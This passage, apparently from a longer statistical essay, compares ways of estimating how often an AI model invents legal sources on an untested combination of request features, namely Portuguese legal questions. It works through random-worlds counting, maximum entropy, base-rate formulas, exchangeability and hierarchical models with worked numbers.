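This formula is a special case of Dempster's rule of combination, from the theory of belief functions. *Two Theories of Probability* traces the theory to work that A. P. Dempster published in the 1960s. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* explains that a belief function gives each proposition both a belief and a plausibility, which is one minus the belief in its negation. The gap between them represents evidence that doesn't favour either side. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from two independent pieces of evidence, drops the contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest. In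 Nixon's case, each rate divides all its weight between "pacifist" and "not a pacifist", so there is no gap and the rule reduces to the formula above.

The formula divides zero by zero if one rate is 100% and the other is 0%. Suppose almost all Quakers are pacifists and almost no Republicans are. If one Quaker in a million and one Republican in a thousand are exceptions, the credence that Nixon is a pacifist is 99.9%. Swapping the two figures makes it 0.1%, and making them equal gives 50%. "Almost all" and "almost none" don't settle which of these cases applies, so the share of worlds approaches no single value and the method gives no credence. Bacchus and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it shows that we need to know how strong each generalisation is.

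On the other hand, a single rate of 0% or 100% overrides any rate in between. This is worrying when the rates come from tests. If the model had invented no sources in the 500 Portuguese prompts, and testers took the rate to be 0%, the tenant's credence would be 0 even if half of all legal answers failed. But the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, after 500 answers without a failure.

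### Whether 0.28% is reasonable

For the tenant, the odds are 60/440 from the legal prompts and 10/490 from the Portuguese ones. Their product is about 1/359, which corresponds to a credence of 0.28%. The formula in Loui's paper gives the same number because its denominator, 1 − x − y + 2xy, equals xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Bacchus and colleagues, however, reach theirs by counting worlds.

The tenant's request doesn't have to be the only legal request in Portuguese, since the theorem also holds if the overlap is very small compared with both classes. If subject and language were unrelated, the overlap would be an eighth of each class. That isn't very small, but counting the worlds for an overlap of that size still gives only about 0.36%.

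A smaller case shows why the result is so low. Suppose the legal and Portuguese classes each have four requests and one failure, and the tenant's request is the only one in both. If the tenant's answer fails, it is the one failure in both classes, which gives one possible world. If it doesn't fail, one of the three other legal answers does, and so does one of the three other Portuguese answers, which gives nine more. The tenant's answer fails in one of these ten worlds, so two failure rates of 25% combine to a credence of 10%.

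Bacchus and colleagues defend this pattern by arguing that two independent bodies of evidence for the same conclusion should support it more strongly together than either does alone. They apply the same reasoning to low rates. If 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, Kyburg's strength rule gives a credence of 0.2 that Morgan, a Republican banker, is a pacifist. Bacchus and colleagues treat the two low rates as separate pieces of evidence against it and get a credence below 0.2.

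The defence works for some kinds of evidence. Suppose a citation initially has a 50% chance of being invented, and two people check it by unrelated methods. Based only on their own findings, one puts that chance at 12% and the other at 2%. Each has found a reason to trust the citation, so anyone who hears from both should trust it more than either checker does.

Subgroup rates are different. Bacchus and colleagues suggest treating them as independent because each rate comes from almost entirely different individuals. Using different prompts for each rate does make the sampling errors independent, but it doesn't show that a request's subject and its language affect the model independently. If the two interact, Portuguese legal requests could fail far more often than 0.28% of the time.

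Leaving the base rate out of the evidence also makes 50% the neutral point, so even the 12% rate counts as evidence against a failure. Two subgroups with the average rate of 5% would also combine to 0.28%, and a third would lower the credence to 0.015%. A tester could make almost any request look safe by measuring rates for enough of its features.

Philosophers have studied the same kind of multiplication as a way to combine people's opinions. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg call it upco, or multiplicative pooling, and argue that it is especially suited to opinions about chances. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Dietrich showed in 2010 that combining such opinions this way in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

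This can give a very different answer from multiplying the odds of two rates. Suppose two testers are estimating the same failure rate and start with no view about it. One sees 60 failures in 500 answers, the other sees 10 in 500, and each assigns a probability to every possible rate. Multiplying their probabilities for each rate, then rescaling, gives the same result as seeing 70 failures in 1,000 answers, a distribution centred on about 7%. This is still the wrong credence for the tenant, because legal and Portuguese prompts don't share a failure rate. But it shows that combining evidence by multiplication doesn't have to give a result below both rates.

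### Why a sample says nothing about untested requests

All these calculations assume that the model fails on 12% of legal requests, but the testers know only that it failed on 12% of the 500 legal prompts in the suite. Bacchus and colleagues concede that their method doesn't support this inference from a sample to the whole population. In their example, about 90% of the birds in an inspected sample fly. The method still assigns a credence of 1/2 to the claim that a bird outside the sample flies, as if nobody had inspected any birds, because it treats birds inside and outside the sample as two unrelated populations.

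Counting by hand shows why. Suppose testers have tried four legal requests and seen one failure, and the tenant's request is a fifth, untested one. For every way the four tested answers could have turned out, there is one world in which the tenant's answer fails and one in which it doesn't. The credence that the tenant's answer fails is therefore 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after five million tests with any number of failures. It would change only if the vocabulary changed, for instance by dividing answers into three kinds instead of two. Carnap noticed a related problem with his own version of the method, and Bacchus and colleagues say this was apparently why he lost enthusiasm for the method.

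To use the test results, testers must therefore separately accept that the rate in the sample is also the rate in the whole class. Bacchus and colleagues mention Kyburg's suggestion that people may accept a statement as evidence once they believe it strongly enough. Testers can then add to the evidence that 12% of all legal requests and 2% of all Portuguese requests fail, and the theorems apply. But the method gives no reason to believe those statements. If there are many untested legal requests, close to half of them fail in almost every world, so under this way of counting, a sample with a 12% failure rate is almost certainly unrepresentative.

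Testers could instead enter the rate as an uncertain belief. *Generating New Beliefs From Old*, a 1994 paper by the same four researchers, extends the method so that the evidence can include credences as well as facts. A tester might be 90% confident that about 12% of all legal requests fail, and could revise that confidence if the sample turned out to be biased. The remaining 10% is spread over worlds in which the failure rate is nearly always close to 50%, which raises the credence that a legal request fails from about 12% to about 16%. The tester also has to supply the 90%, because counting worlds doesn't produce it.

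Bacchus and colleagues describe a variant that does learn from samples. It assumes that things have an unknown propensity to show a property and that every propensity is equally likely at the start. Its drawback is that it also learns from unrepresentative samples. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall. A tester who used it with only the legal rate as evidence would have a credence near 12% for questions about cooking.

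## Maximum entropy and the role of the base rate

The credence of 0.28% comes from counting worlds that fit the two subgroup rates, without using the base rate. Adding the base rate can change the count a lot. In the small case of four legal and four Portuguese requests, with one failure in each group and only the tenant's request in both, the tenant's answer failed in one of ten worlds. Suppose we add 13 requests that belong to neither group, and 3 of the 20 answers fail.

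If the tenant's answer fails, it is the only failure in either subgroup, and the other two failures are among the 13 added requests, which can happen in 78 ways. If the tenant's answer doesn't fail, the three failures are one of the three other legal answers, one of the three other Portuguese answers and one of the 13 added requests, which gives 3 × 3 × 13 = 117 worlds. The tenant's answer therefore fails in 78 of 195 worlds, or 40%. Each subgroup's 25% failure rate looked low when there was nothing to compare it with, but it is high compared with the 15% failure rate for the whole set of requests.

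### From counting worlds to entropy

Counting by hand is hopeless for thousands of requests, but the principle of maximum entropy offers a shortcut. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possibilities. If their probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

An even split between failure and success has an entropy of 0.69, a split of 5% and 95% has an entropy of 0.20, and certainty has an entropy of 0. To apply the principle, a person writes down what they know as constraints on the distribution and then adopts the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them. The usual justification, given by Bacchus and colleagues, is that this distribution adds the least information to the constraints. With no constraints, it makes all possibilities equally likely. If the only constraint is that at most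 30% of requests fail, it puts the failure rate at exactly 30%, which is as close to an even split as the constraint allows.

Grove and colleagues connect maximum entropy to counting possible worlds. If r of N requests fail, the number of worlds is the number of ways to choose the r failures, N!/(r!(N − r)!). Replacing each factorial m! with the rough approximation mᵐ turns this into e^(NH), where H is the entropy of the split between failures and successes. For 100 requests, there are about 75 million worlds with 5 failures and about 10²⁹ with 50. This advantage of high entropy grows exponentially with N, so in a large domain, nearly all the worlds that fit the evidence have proportions close to those of greatest entropy.

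Grove and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when the evidence consists of known rates, including rates within subgroups. In that case, exactly one distribution has the greatest entropy, and its probabilities equal the credences from counting worlds, provided the individual's class makes up more than 0% of the domain. They credit the basic idea to nineteenth-century thermodynamics, where James Clerk Maxwell and Josiah Willard Gibbs used it for large numbers of particles. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson brought it into automated reasoning in 1986. He had first accepted every distribution that fitted the known probabilities, as Boole's limits do, but the resulting ranges were usually too wide to be useful.

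The proof covers only one-place properties, which a thing can have by itself, such as being in Portuguese, and not relations, such as one prompt being a translation of another. Counting worlds that contain relations still makes sense, but Grove and colleagues suspect that entropy then has no role. The proof covers the tenant's case because subject, language and failure are all one-place properties. But if testers had translated their Portuguese prompts from English ones in the suite, they could not enter that fact as a constraint on proportions.

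### The tenant's credence with the base rate included

Suppose the suite's totals hold for 4,000 real requests, some of which may be both about law and in Portuguese. The constraints are the numbers of requests and failures in the whole set and in each subgroup. They do not fix the size of the overlap.

There are eight kinds of request, since each one is legal or not, is in Portuguese or not, and either fails, meaning the answer invents a source, or doesn't. Entropy is greatest when subject and language are independent both among the failures and among the other answers, because any link between them would add information beyond the constraints. Of the 200 failures, 60 (30%) are legal, so 3 of the 10 Portuguese failures should be legal. Of the 3,800 other answers, 440 (about 11.6%) are legal, and the same share of the 490 other Portuguese answers is 56.7.

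| Kind of request | Failures | Other answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and Portuguese | 3.0 | 56.7 | 5.0% |
| Legal only | 57.0 | 383.3 | 12.9% |
| Portuguese only | 7.0 | 433.3 | 1.6% |
| Neither | 133.0 | 2,926.7 | 4.3% |

The credence that the tenant's answer fails is 5.0%. A formula gives the same result without the table:

odds in the overlap = odds(legal) × odds(Portuguese) / odds(base rate).

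The numbers are 0.136 × 0.0204 / 0.0526 = 0.053. The multipliers for law and Portuguese, 2.6 and 0.39, almost cancel out.

A subgroup whose rate equals the base rate no longer changes the estimate, as one would hope. With a base rate of 5%, two subgroups with rates of 5% combine to 5%, whereas leaving out the base rate gave 0.28%. Two subgroups with rates of 12% combine to 26%, because each feature raises the odds.

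A plain average of the tenant's two rates gives 7%. This might suit someone who thinks one of the two rates must be right for Portuguese legal requests and has no idea which. But the average doesn't depend on the base rate, even though the base rate affects what the subgroup rates mean. If the whole suite had a failure rate of 2%, being in Portuguese would be uninformative and the formula would give 12%. If that rate were 12%, being about law would be uninformative and the formula would give 2%.

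### When hardly any requests are both

The calculation also produced a size for the overlap, about 1.5% of all requests. If testers have a better estimate, for example because they know that people rarely ask legal questions in Portuguese, they can add it as another constraint. In the distribution with the greatest entropy, being in Portuguese then multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for legal requests as for all others.

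When the overlap is nearly empty, that factor comes straight from the suite. Prompts in neither subgroup failed 130 times in 3,000, which is odds of 0.0453, and Portuguese prompts had odds of 0.0204, so being in Portuguese multiplies the odds by 0.45. Applying this to the legal odds of 0.136 gives 0.061, or a credence of 5.8%. The formula is the same as before except for the divisor:

odds in the overlap = odds(legal) × odds(Portuguese) / odds(neither).

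A larger overlap lowers the credence, because the ten Portuguese failures have to be spread over more legal requests.

| Overlap as a share of requests | Credence |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 5.8% |
| 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 3.8% |

The first row is the limit as the overlap shrinks to zero. If the overlap were exactly zero, its failure rate would be zero divided by zero. Grove and colleagues illustrate the problem with penguins, whose share of the domain is close to zero. In one case, the evidence says that almost no penguins fly. In another, it says nothing about whether they fly. The maximum-entropy distribution is the same in both cases because it contains no penguins. Yet counting worlds gives a credence of 0 that Tweety the penguin flies in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

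The second formula also explains the 0.28%. Without evidence about requests outside the two subgroups, about half of them fail in nearly every world. Their odds of failing are then 1, so dividing by those odds changes nothing and the credence is 0.28%. But the testers have evidence that these requests fail 4.3% of the time, and including it makes the credence about twenty times higher.

### Pollock's formula and Thorn's alternative

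John Pollock arrived at the same 5.0% by another route in 2011. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, restates his argument in terms of frequencies. Pollock considers all the ways of choosing an outcome and two classes that have the known frequencies. If the domain is very large, the rate in the overlap is close to the same value in almost all of them. With subgroup rates r and s and a base rate a, this value is

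rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs].

For the tenant, this is 0.00228/0.0454, or 5.0%. Converting it to odds gives the formula that divides by the odds of the base rate.

Thorn objects that the argument makes people far too certain about the rate in the overlap. In the 4,000 requests, there are about eight times as many ways for 3 of the 10 Portuguese failures to be legal as for 6 of them to be. With 400,000 requests in the same proportions, there are about 10⁸⁸ times as many ways for 300 of the 1,000 Portuguese failures to be legal as for 600. Someone who took these counts literally would be as sure of a 5% failure rate as Ana was of 7%, without having seen any answers to Portuguese legal questions. Maximum entropy has the same defect because it rests on the same kind of count. It may be reasonable to have a 5% credence that the tenant's answer will be a failure, but a law firm shouldn't plan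 on 50 failures in the next thousand such answers.

Thorn's other main objection is to the base rate itself. If two classes each have a rate of 50% and the base rate is 1%, Pollock's formula gives 99%. Thorn finds this peculiar, particularly because Pollock takes the base rate over all objects. Hardly any objects in the universe are gun owners, for example, so the formula gives extreme results for gun ownership.

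Testers can instead calculate the base rate from their whole test suite, but the result then depends on what else is in the suite. Suppose they add 4,000 arithmetic prompts on which the model never invents a source. The base rate falls to 2.5%, and the tenant's credence rises from 5.0% to 9.8%, although nobody has learned anything about law or Portuguese. The credence rises because a failure rate of 2% is now only slightly below the base rate. The base rate should therefore come from prompts that are otherwise similar to those in the subgroups, and testers have to judge which prompts those are.

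Thorn's own solution doesn't use a base rate. His class consists of the pairs behind the formula in Loui's paper, each made up of one legal and one Portuguese request with the same outcome, so the tenant's credence is again 0.28%. The class includes the tenant's request paired with itself. Thorn argues that this class is more specific than either subgroup, so its rate should take precedence over theirs. His result agrees with Pollock's formula when the base rate is 50%.

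A referee pointed out that one could just as well form triples of one legal and two Portuguese requests, which would count the Portuguese rate twice and give the tenant a credence of about 0.006%. Thorn responds by limiting the size of such groups, which allows a further class to restore the original answer. He concedes that he has no direct and compelling argument for a limit, but argues that without one the preference for specific classes would defeat every direct inference.

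Thorn also defends his result by its consequences. For example, if one class has a rate of 50%, the combined estimate equals the other class's rate. He finds this plausible because membership of a class with a 50% rate is no evidence either way. But that is true only if the base rate is also 50%. In a suite with a failure rate of 5%, a case from a subgroup that fails half the time is ten times as likely to fail as the average case.

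In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. In the building's south-facing apartments, 60% of residents own a car, and on the third floor, 40% do. Thorn's credence that Robert owns a car is 50%. If 20% of the whole building's residents own cars, both facts about Robert make it more likely that he does, and the base-rate formula gives 80%. If 80% of them own cars, both facts make it less likely that he does, and the formula gives 20%.

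Thorn accepts that the base rate can matter. Suppose there are six requests, where four are legal, four are Portuguese and two are both. Two of the four requests in each subgroup fail, and four requests fail in all, so neither request in the overlap fails. Thorn replies that his method doesn't apply here, because the rate in the overlap follows from the evidence. That fairly describes his method's scope, but it is hard to see why a base rate should count when it determines the answer and not when it only makes some answers more likely. The base rate of a test suite is always available, so the formulas that use it are the better choice there.

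### What it takes for the effects to combine this way

Both base-rate formulas assume that subject and language don't interact in their effect on the odds. Suppose the model has read thousands of English judgments and very few Portuguese ones. It rarely invents sources when answering Portuguese questions about cooking, because they don't call for any. On English legal questions, it can often recall a real case. Only Portuguese legal questions call for sources when the model has few real ones to recall. It might fail on 30% of them, at seven times the odds the second formula predicts, and the test results would be the same.

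The principle of maximum entropy can't establish that there is no interaction. It gives 5.8% only on the generous reading of the test results, where the 12% and 2% also cover the few requests that are both Portuguese and legal. On the strict reading, no constraint applies to those requests, so the maximum-entropy distribution splits them evenly between failures and successes, and the credence becomes 50%. This is the penguin problem again, since the measured proportions are the same on both readings and the only difference is which requests the rates cover.

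Few testers would accept 50% for the tenant, because they expect what they have learned about law and Portuguese separately to carry over to the combination. That expectation is a belief about how the model works, so a tester who reports 5.8% should state it, and could support it by testing whether other pairs of features combine in this way.

Testers can also add what they know about the model as a constraint. If they are sure that the model invents sources at least as often for Portuguese legal questions as for other legal questions, they can require a failure rate of at least 12% in the overlap. The credence is then exactly 12%, the permitted value closest to what the other constraints alone would give. But testers have to express what they know as a statement about rates, which can be difficult for causal knowledge. Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge that both maximum entropy and their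 own method give strange answers when people enter causal information in the most obvious way, but they say that a more careful representation solves the problem.

### How the choice of labels affects the credence

The answer can also depend on the vocabulary. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, someone who has only the word "white" and no evidence has a credence of 1/2 that an object is white. If they divide the things that aren't white into red and blue ones, the credence falls to 1/3, even though they have learned nothing about the object.

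Halpern and Koller give a similar example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If the only word available to describe an object is "colourful", maximum entropy gives a credence of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If "colourful" instead means red, blue or green, and an object can have any combination of these colours, including none, then seven of the eight combinations are colourful, so the credence becomes 7/8.

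Bacchus and colleagues cited a 1995 result by Halpern and Koller as showing that essentially no interesting method of going beyond deduction gives the same answer in every vocabulary. Halpern and Koller later found that their original claim was too broad, after Manfred Jaeger showed in 1996 how to construct a counterexample, but the corrected results still severely limit such methods.

The first concerns methods whose conclusions never change when someone adds definitions or other statements that have no logical consequences for the original question. Halpern and Koller call these methods robust and prove that they can do almost nothing beyond deduction. For example, if deduction shows only that a probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive, a robust method can add only that it isn't exactly 0 or 1.

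The second result concerns methods that only have to give the same answer after a faithful translation from one vocabulary to another. These are equally limited when the evidence consists of facts about the world, which Halpern and Koller take to include statistics such as "90% of birds fly". If the evidence is a set of subgroup rates that doesn't determine the overlap, such a method can't narrow the range that arithmetic gives.

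They also prove that no method can be independent of vocabulary and still treat unrelated properties as independent by default. Maximum entropy does treat them as independent. To see the idea behind these proofs, suppose a method gives "colourful" some probability between 0 and 1 when there is no evidence. It must then give "red", "blue" and "green" that same probability each, because only the word has changed. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and an object can be only one of these, the probability that it is colourful must also be three times as high, which is a contradiction.

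One reply is that vocabulary carries information. People who distinguish red from blue may do so because the difference matters in their surroundings, and machine learning researchers have long accepted that nobody can generalise from data without some such bias. Halpern and Koller think this is partly right, but they point out that it would be odd for two agents who have not yet observed anything to disagree about the distance to a tree just because one has a colour sensor and the other a temperature sensor. They propose a compromise in which a person decides which changes of vocabulary are reasonable and uses a method that those changes don't affect. The reasonable changes might include replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not replacing "red" with "sparrow".

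Knowing the base rate removes much of the dependence on vocabulary. If we know that half of all birds fly, the credence that Tweety the bird flies is 1/2 whether the vocabulary has "bird" and "flies" or "bird" and "flying bird". But the credence that Opus, about whom nothing is known, is a bird is 1/2 in the first vocabulary and 2/3 in the second. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that when a credence changes with the vocabulary in this way, the evidence may be insufficient to settle it.

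The tenant's 5.0% is fairly stable by this standard. It stays the same if testers split invented sources into judgments, articles and books, or split the other languages into twenty, because the totals are already fixed. It falls to 4.6% if they split Portuguese legal requests into Brazilian and European law, because the extra category makes the overlap larger. If they also fix the size of the overlap, it stays at 5.0%.

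Labels with their own measured rates can distort the estimate more. Suppose a second tester labels the 500 legal prompts "needs a citation" and enters this as a third subgroup with a rate of 12%. If the calculation leaves out that the two labels cover the same prompts, it multiplies the odds by 2.6 a second time, and the tenant's credence rises from 5.0% to 12%. Including the overlap brings it back to 5.0%. Testers should therefore count how many prompts carry each pair of labels and use those counts as constraints wherever the suite reflects real requests. This takes little extra work because nobody has to check more answers.

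## Exchangeability and partial pooling across subgroups

The maximum entropy estimate that the tenant's answer has a 5.8% chance of failing assumes that subject and language don't interact, and it leaves almost no uncertainty about that rate. Testers who count worlds can't learn anything about unchecked answers from a sample. Statisticians avoid both problems by treating failure rates and interactions as unknowns and estimating them from the checked answers. This requires testers to judge which answers are similar enough to be evidence about each other, a judgement they can state precisely using exchangeability.

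### Exchangeable answers and an unknown rate

A person regards a series of answers as exchangeable if their order makes no difference to her credences. With three legal answers, for instance, she must think it equally likely that only the first will fail, that only the second will, and that only the third will. Let Xᵢ be 1 if answer i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The answers are exchangeable if her probability P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) stays the same under any reordering of the values x₁, …, xₙ.

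This is a weaker condition than independence with a known rate, under which the first 500 answers would tell a tester nothing about the next one. Exchangeable answers can be evidence about each other. Bruno De Finetti, whose permissive view of credences Devanesan discusses, proved in 1937 what such credences must look like. If a series is exchangeable and could continue forever, the probability of any particular sequence of n answers with k failures is

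P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

Here θ is a possible failure rate and F is a probability distribution over such rates. A person who regards the answers as exchangeable has the same credences as someone who thinks the answers fail independently at a fixed but unknown rate, with F describing their uncertainty about that rate. The first person doesn't have to believe that such a rate exists.

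The theorem partly answers the complaint that credences can be coherent without reflecting anything in the world. Two people may start with very different distributions F, but if both regard the answers as exchangeable and neither rules out any range of rates, their credences about the next answer will converge as they both observe the same growing set of answers.

Exchangeable outcomes can be modeled with an unknown rate only if the series could continue forever and stay exchangeable. If someone knows that exactly one of two answers in a folder fails and opens them in random order, the outcomes are exchangeable, but after seeing the failure she is certain that the other answer is fine. This makes their covariance negative, which no unknown rate can produce. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, note that in an infinite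 exchangeable series the covariance between any two outcomes equals the variance of the unknown rate, so it can't be negative.

Ana and Bruno agreed about one answer but not about a long run of them because F had a different spread for each. If one tester knows that the failure rate is 5%, and another thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, both give the next answer a 5% chance of failing. But the chance of seeing no failure in 50 answers is 7.7% for the first tester and 48% for the second.

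The two testers also learn differently, which a report of only "5%" doesn't show. After 50 answers without a failure, the first tester still gives the next one a 5% chance of failing, while the second tester's estimate has dropped to about 0.16%. If the first answer fails, the second tester's estimate rises to 9.8%.

This also explains why samples never change the predictions made by counting worlds. Treating every possible combination of outcomes as equally likely is the same as being certain that answers fail independently at a rate of 50%. F then has no spread, so no evidence can change it.

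### Exchangeable within subgroups

Few testers would regard all 4,000 answers in the suite as exchangeable. A failure on a legal prompt should raise their credence in another legal failure more than in a failure on a cooking question. Partial exchangeability allows for this by treating answers as exchangeable within each subgroup and the subgroups' failure rates as exchangeable with each other. Before seeing any results, a tester therefore has no reason to expect a higher rate in one subgroup than in another. Applying de Finetti's theorem at both levels gives a hierarchical model, in which each subgroup has its own unknown rate, drawn from a common distribution that is also unknown.

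Testers who ignored the subgroups would use the 5% base rate for everything. Testers who treated each subgroup as entirely separate would use only its own answers, however few. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a standard formula from survey statistics:

estimate = γ × (subgroup's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (rate predicted from the other subgroups), where γ = τ² / (τ² + d).

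Here d is the sampling variance of the subgroup's own rate, and τ² is the variance of the true subgroup rates around the predicted ones. The estimate shrinks towards the prediction, and it shrinks more when the subgroup has few answers or when true subgroup rates tend to be close to their predictions.

One of the five patent prompts failed, a rate of 20%. If true failure rates across legal topics vary around 12% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, γ is 0.07 and the estimate for patents is 12.6%. With 500 patent answers and the same failure rate, γ would be 0.88 and the estimate 19.1%. The weight on the narrower class grows gradually with its size, so nobody has to decide how many prompts make a class "suitable" for Reichenbach's rule.

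Variation between subgroups can also make an overall score less certain. Lin and colleagues tested six small language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. One model, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 72.5% across subjects but ranged from 39% in its worst subject to 95% in its best. If all the questions were independent, the 95% margins of error on the six models' averages would be 0.7 to 0.8 points. Lin and colleagues instead treated questions as exchangeable within a subject and subjects as exchangeable within a broad field, which gave margins of 3.3 to 5.3 points.

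The differences between subjects weren't just noise. Lin and colleagues repeatedly split each subject's questions into random halves, and the correlation between a model's subject scores on the two halves ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the model and field. They say this is consistent with their assumptions but that no single benchmark run can prove exchangeability.

The wider margins apply to estimates of a model's ability on subjects like those in the test. Someone who only wants the score on the same 14,042 questions can check a random 5,000 of them and estimate it to within 1.54 points with 95% confidence, without modelling the subjects. The tenant's question is harder because it concerns a combination that isn't in the suite.

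### A model with an interaction

To apply this to the tenant, testers can give each subject and each language its own effect on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of failure = overall level + subject effect + language effect + interaction.

Effects that multiply the odds add to the log-odds. The suite gives an overall level of −3.09 (the log-odds for prompts in neither subgroup), an effect of +1.10 for law and an effect of −0.80 for Portuguese. Without an interaction, the log-odds for legal prompts in Portuguese are the sum of these, −2.79. That is odds of 0.061, or the 5.8% probability from the previous section.

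The model treats each pair's interaction as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 1, about a third of all pairs have an interaction that multiplies or divides the odds by more than 2.7. The earlier formula, which assumes there are no interactions, is the special case where σ is 0.

| σ | Mean credence | 95% range for the rate in the overlap |
|---|---|---|
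| 0 | 5.8% | 5.8% only |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 2.3% to 14% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.9% to 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.1% to 76% |

The tenant's credence is the mean. It rises with σ, even though the interaction is as likely to lower the odds as to raise them, because the failure rate can't fall far below 5.8% but can rise far above it. As σ grows without limit, the mean approaches 50%, and only answers from the overlap itself can then help estimate its rate. Maximum entropy gave the same answer on the strict reading of the test results. Few testers would accept either extreme of σ, and with this model they can choose a value in between.

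With σ = 1, the earlier scenario, in which the model fails on 30% of Portuguese legal questions because it has read few Portuguese judgments, would be unusual but not astonishing. With σ = 0.5, it would be almost four standard deviations from what the testers expected.

These ranges leave out sampling error in the suite's rates. With σ = 0, including it turns the single estimate of 5.8% into a range of 3% to 11%, mostly because the Portuguese effect is estimated from only ten failures. A full hierarchical model would also shrink that effect. If languages typically differ by about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the Portuguese effect would shrink from −0.80 to about −0.57, and the tenant's credence without an interaction would rise to 7.2%.

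The estimate also depends on the scale on which effects are added. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) adds them on the performance measure itself, such as an error rate. For the tenant, that means adding 7.7 points for law to 4.3% and subtracting 2.3 for Portuguese, which gives 9.7%. Both this figure and the 5.8% from log-odds assume no interaction, and the suite's results can't show which is right. Log-odds are safer for rare failures because adding percentage points can produce impossible rates. For example, two subgroups with rates of 2% would combine to −0.3%.

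### Learning how large interactions are

Testers can estimate σ from pairs of features that they have tested together. Suppose the 3,000 prompts outside the tenant's two subgroups include 20 such pairs, for example medical questions in Spanish, with about 100 prompts each. For each pair, testers compare the observed log-odds of failure with the sum of the separate effects. The difference is partly a real interaction and partly sampling error, so across the pairs

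variance of the differences = σ² + average sampling variance.

A pair with four failures in 100 answers has a sampling error of about 0.5 on this scale. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, then σ² is about 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, and σ is about 0.62. The tenant's credence becomes 6.7%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 17%. With only twenty pairs, however, values of σ from about 0.35 to 1.05 would be compatible with these figures, so a careful analysis would average over the possible values.

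With fewer pairs, the result depends heavily on what testers assume about σ before testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for hierarchical models of test results, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025. Some of the paper's example models use a prior for the differences between groups under which σ is rarely above 0.2. That did little harm in those examples, where each group had hundreds or thousands of answers. But testers who used σ = 0.1 for the tenant's interaction would get a range of 4.8% to 7.0%, before sampling error, without testing a single pair. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which would matter here.

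Herlihy and colleagues take a similar approach, with a penalty in place of a prior, to measure how well a system worked for groups of patients defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Their test set had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Their regression pools patients who share one attribute, such as age, and includes a term for every interaction, with a penalty that keeps these terms small unless the data support them. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than each group's own average, especially for small groups. If a group has no patients, however, the data cannot move its own interaction away from zero, whereas a prior with σ above zero at least represents the uncertainty about it.

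This assumes that interactions are exchangeable, so that results on medical questions in Spanish can help testers predict results on legal questions in Portuguese. A tester who knows that the model has read few Portuguese judgments shouldn't treat the tenant's pair as a random draw from all pairs. She could compare it with law in other languages for which the model has read few judgments. If the model fails on those pairs at about 2.7 times the expected odds, the interaction for Portuguese law should be centred on +1, and the rate in the middle of the range rises from 5.8% to 14%. Deciding which pairs are comparable raises the reference class problem again at a higher level, but in a milder form, because the testers can check how well their choice predicts results for pairs they have tested.

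### Ten prompts from the overlap

Now suppose the developer writes ten Portuguese legal prompts and the model invents a source in two of its answers. The raw rate is 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the more common interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and treats the average of the answers as normally distributed. For two failures in ten it runs from −5% to 45%, and for no failures in ten it shrinks to exactly 0%. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with randomly drawn true rates, then checked whether each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals did so only 92.5% of the time.

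Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. Here these give about 6% to 51% and 6% to 52%. They prefer a flat prior so that only the test results determine the interval, and they note that a more informative prior can be arbitrary. But a flat prior is also an assumption. Its mean of 50% pulls the estimate for the tenant up from 20% to 25%, and someone who had seen the other 4,000 answers would not start from 50%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software tool for small tests, uses non-Bayesian statistics but describes Bayesian methods as more principled for inference from small samples.

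Testers can use the rest of the suite through a Beta distribution, a convenient prior for an unknown rate. A Beta prior works like a number of imaginary earlier answers. One with a mean of 6% that is worth 50 answers stands for 3 failures and 47 successes. After k failures in n real answers, the new estimate is

(imaginary failures + k) / (imaginary answers + n).

With two failures in ten, this is 5/60, or 8.3%. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the weight of the prior, and how that changes if the developer tests 200 prompts and again finds a failure rate of 20%.

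| Prior worth | Before testing the overlap | 2 failures in 10 | 40 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers | 6% | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| 50 answers | 6% | 8.3% | 17.2% |
| 200 answers | 6% | 6.7% | 13.0% |

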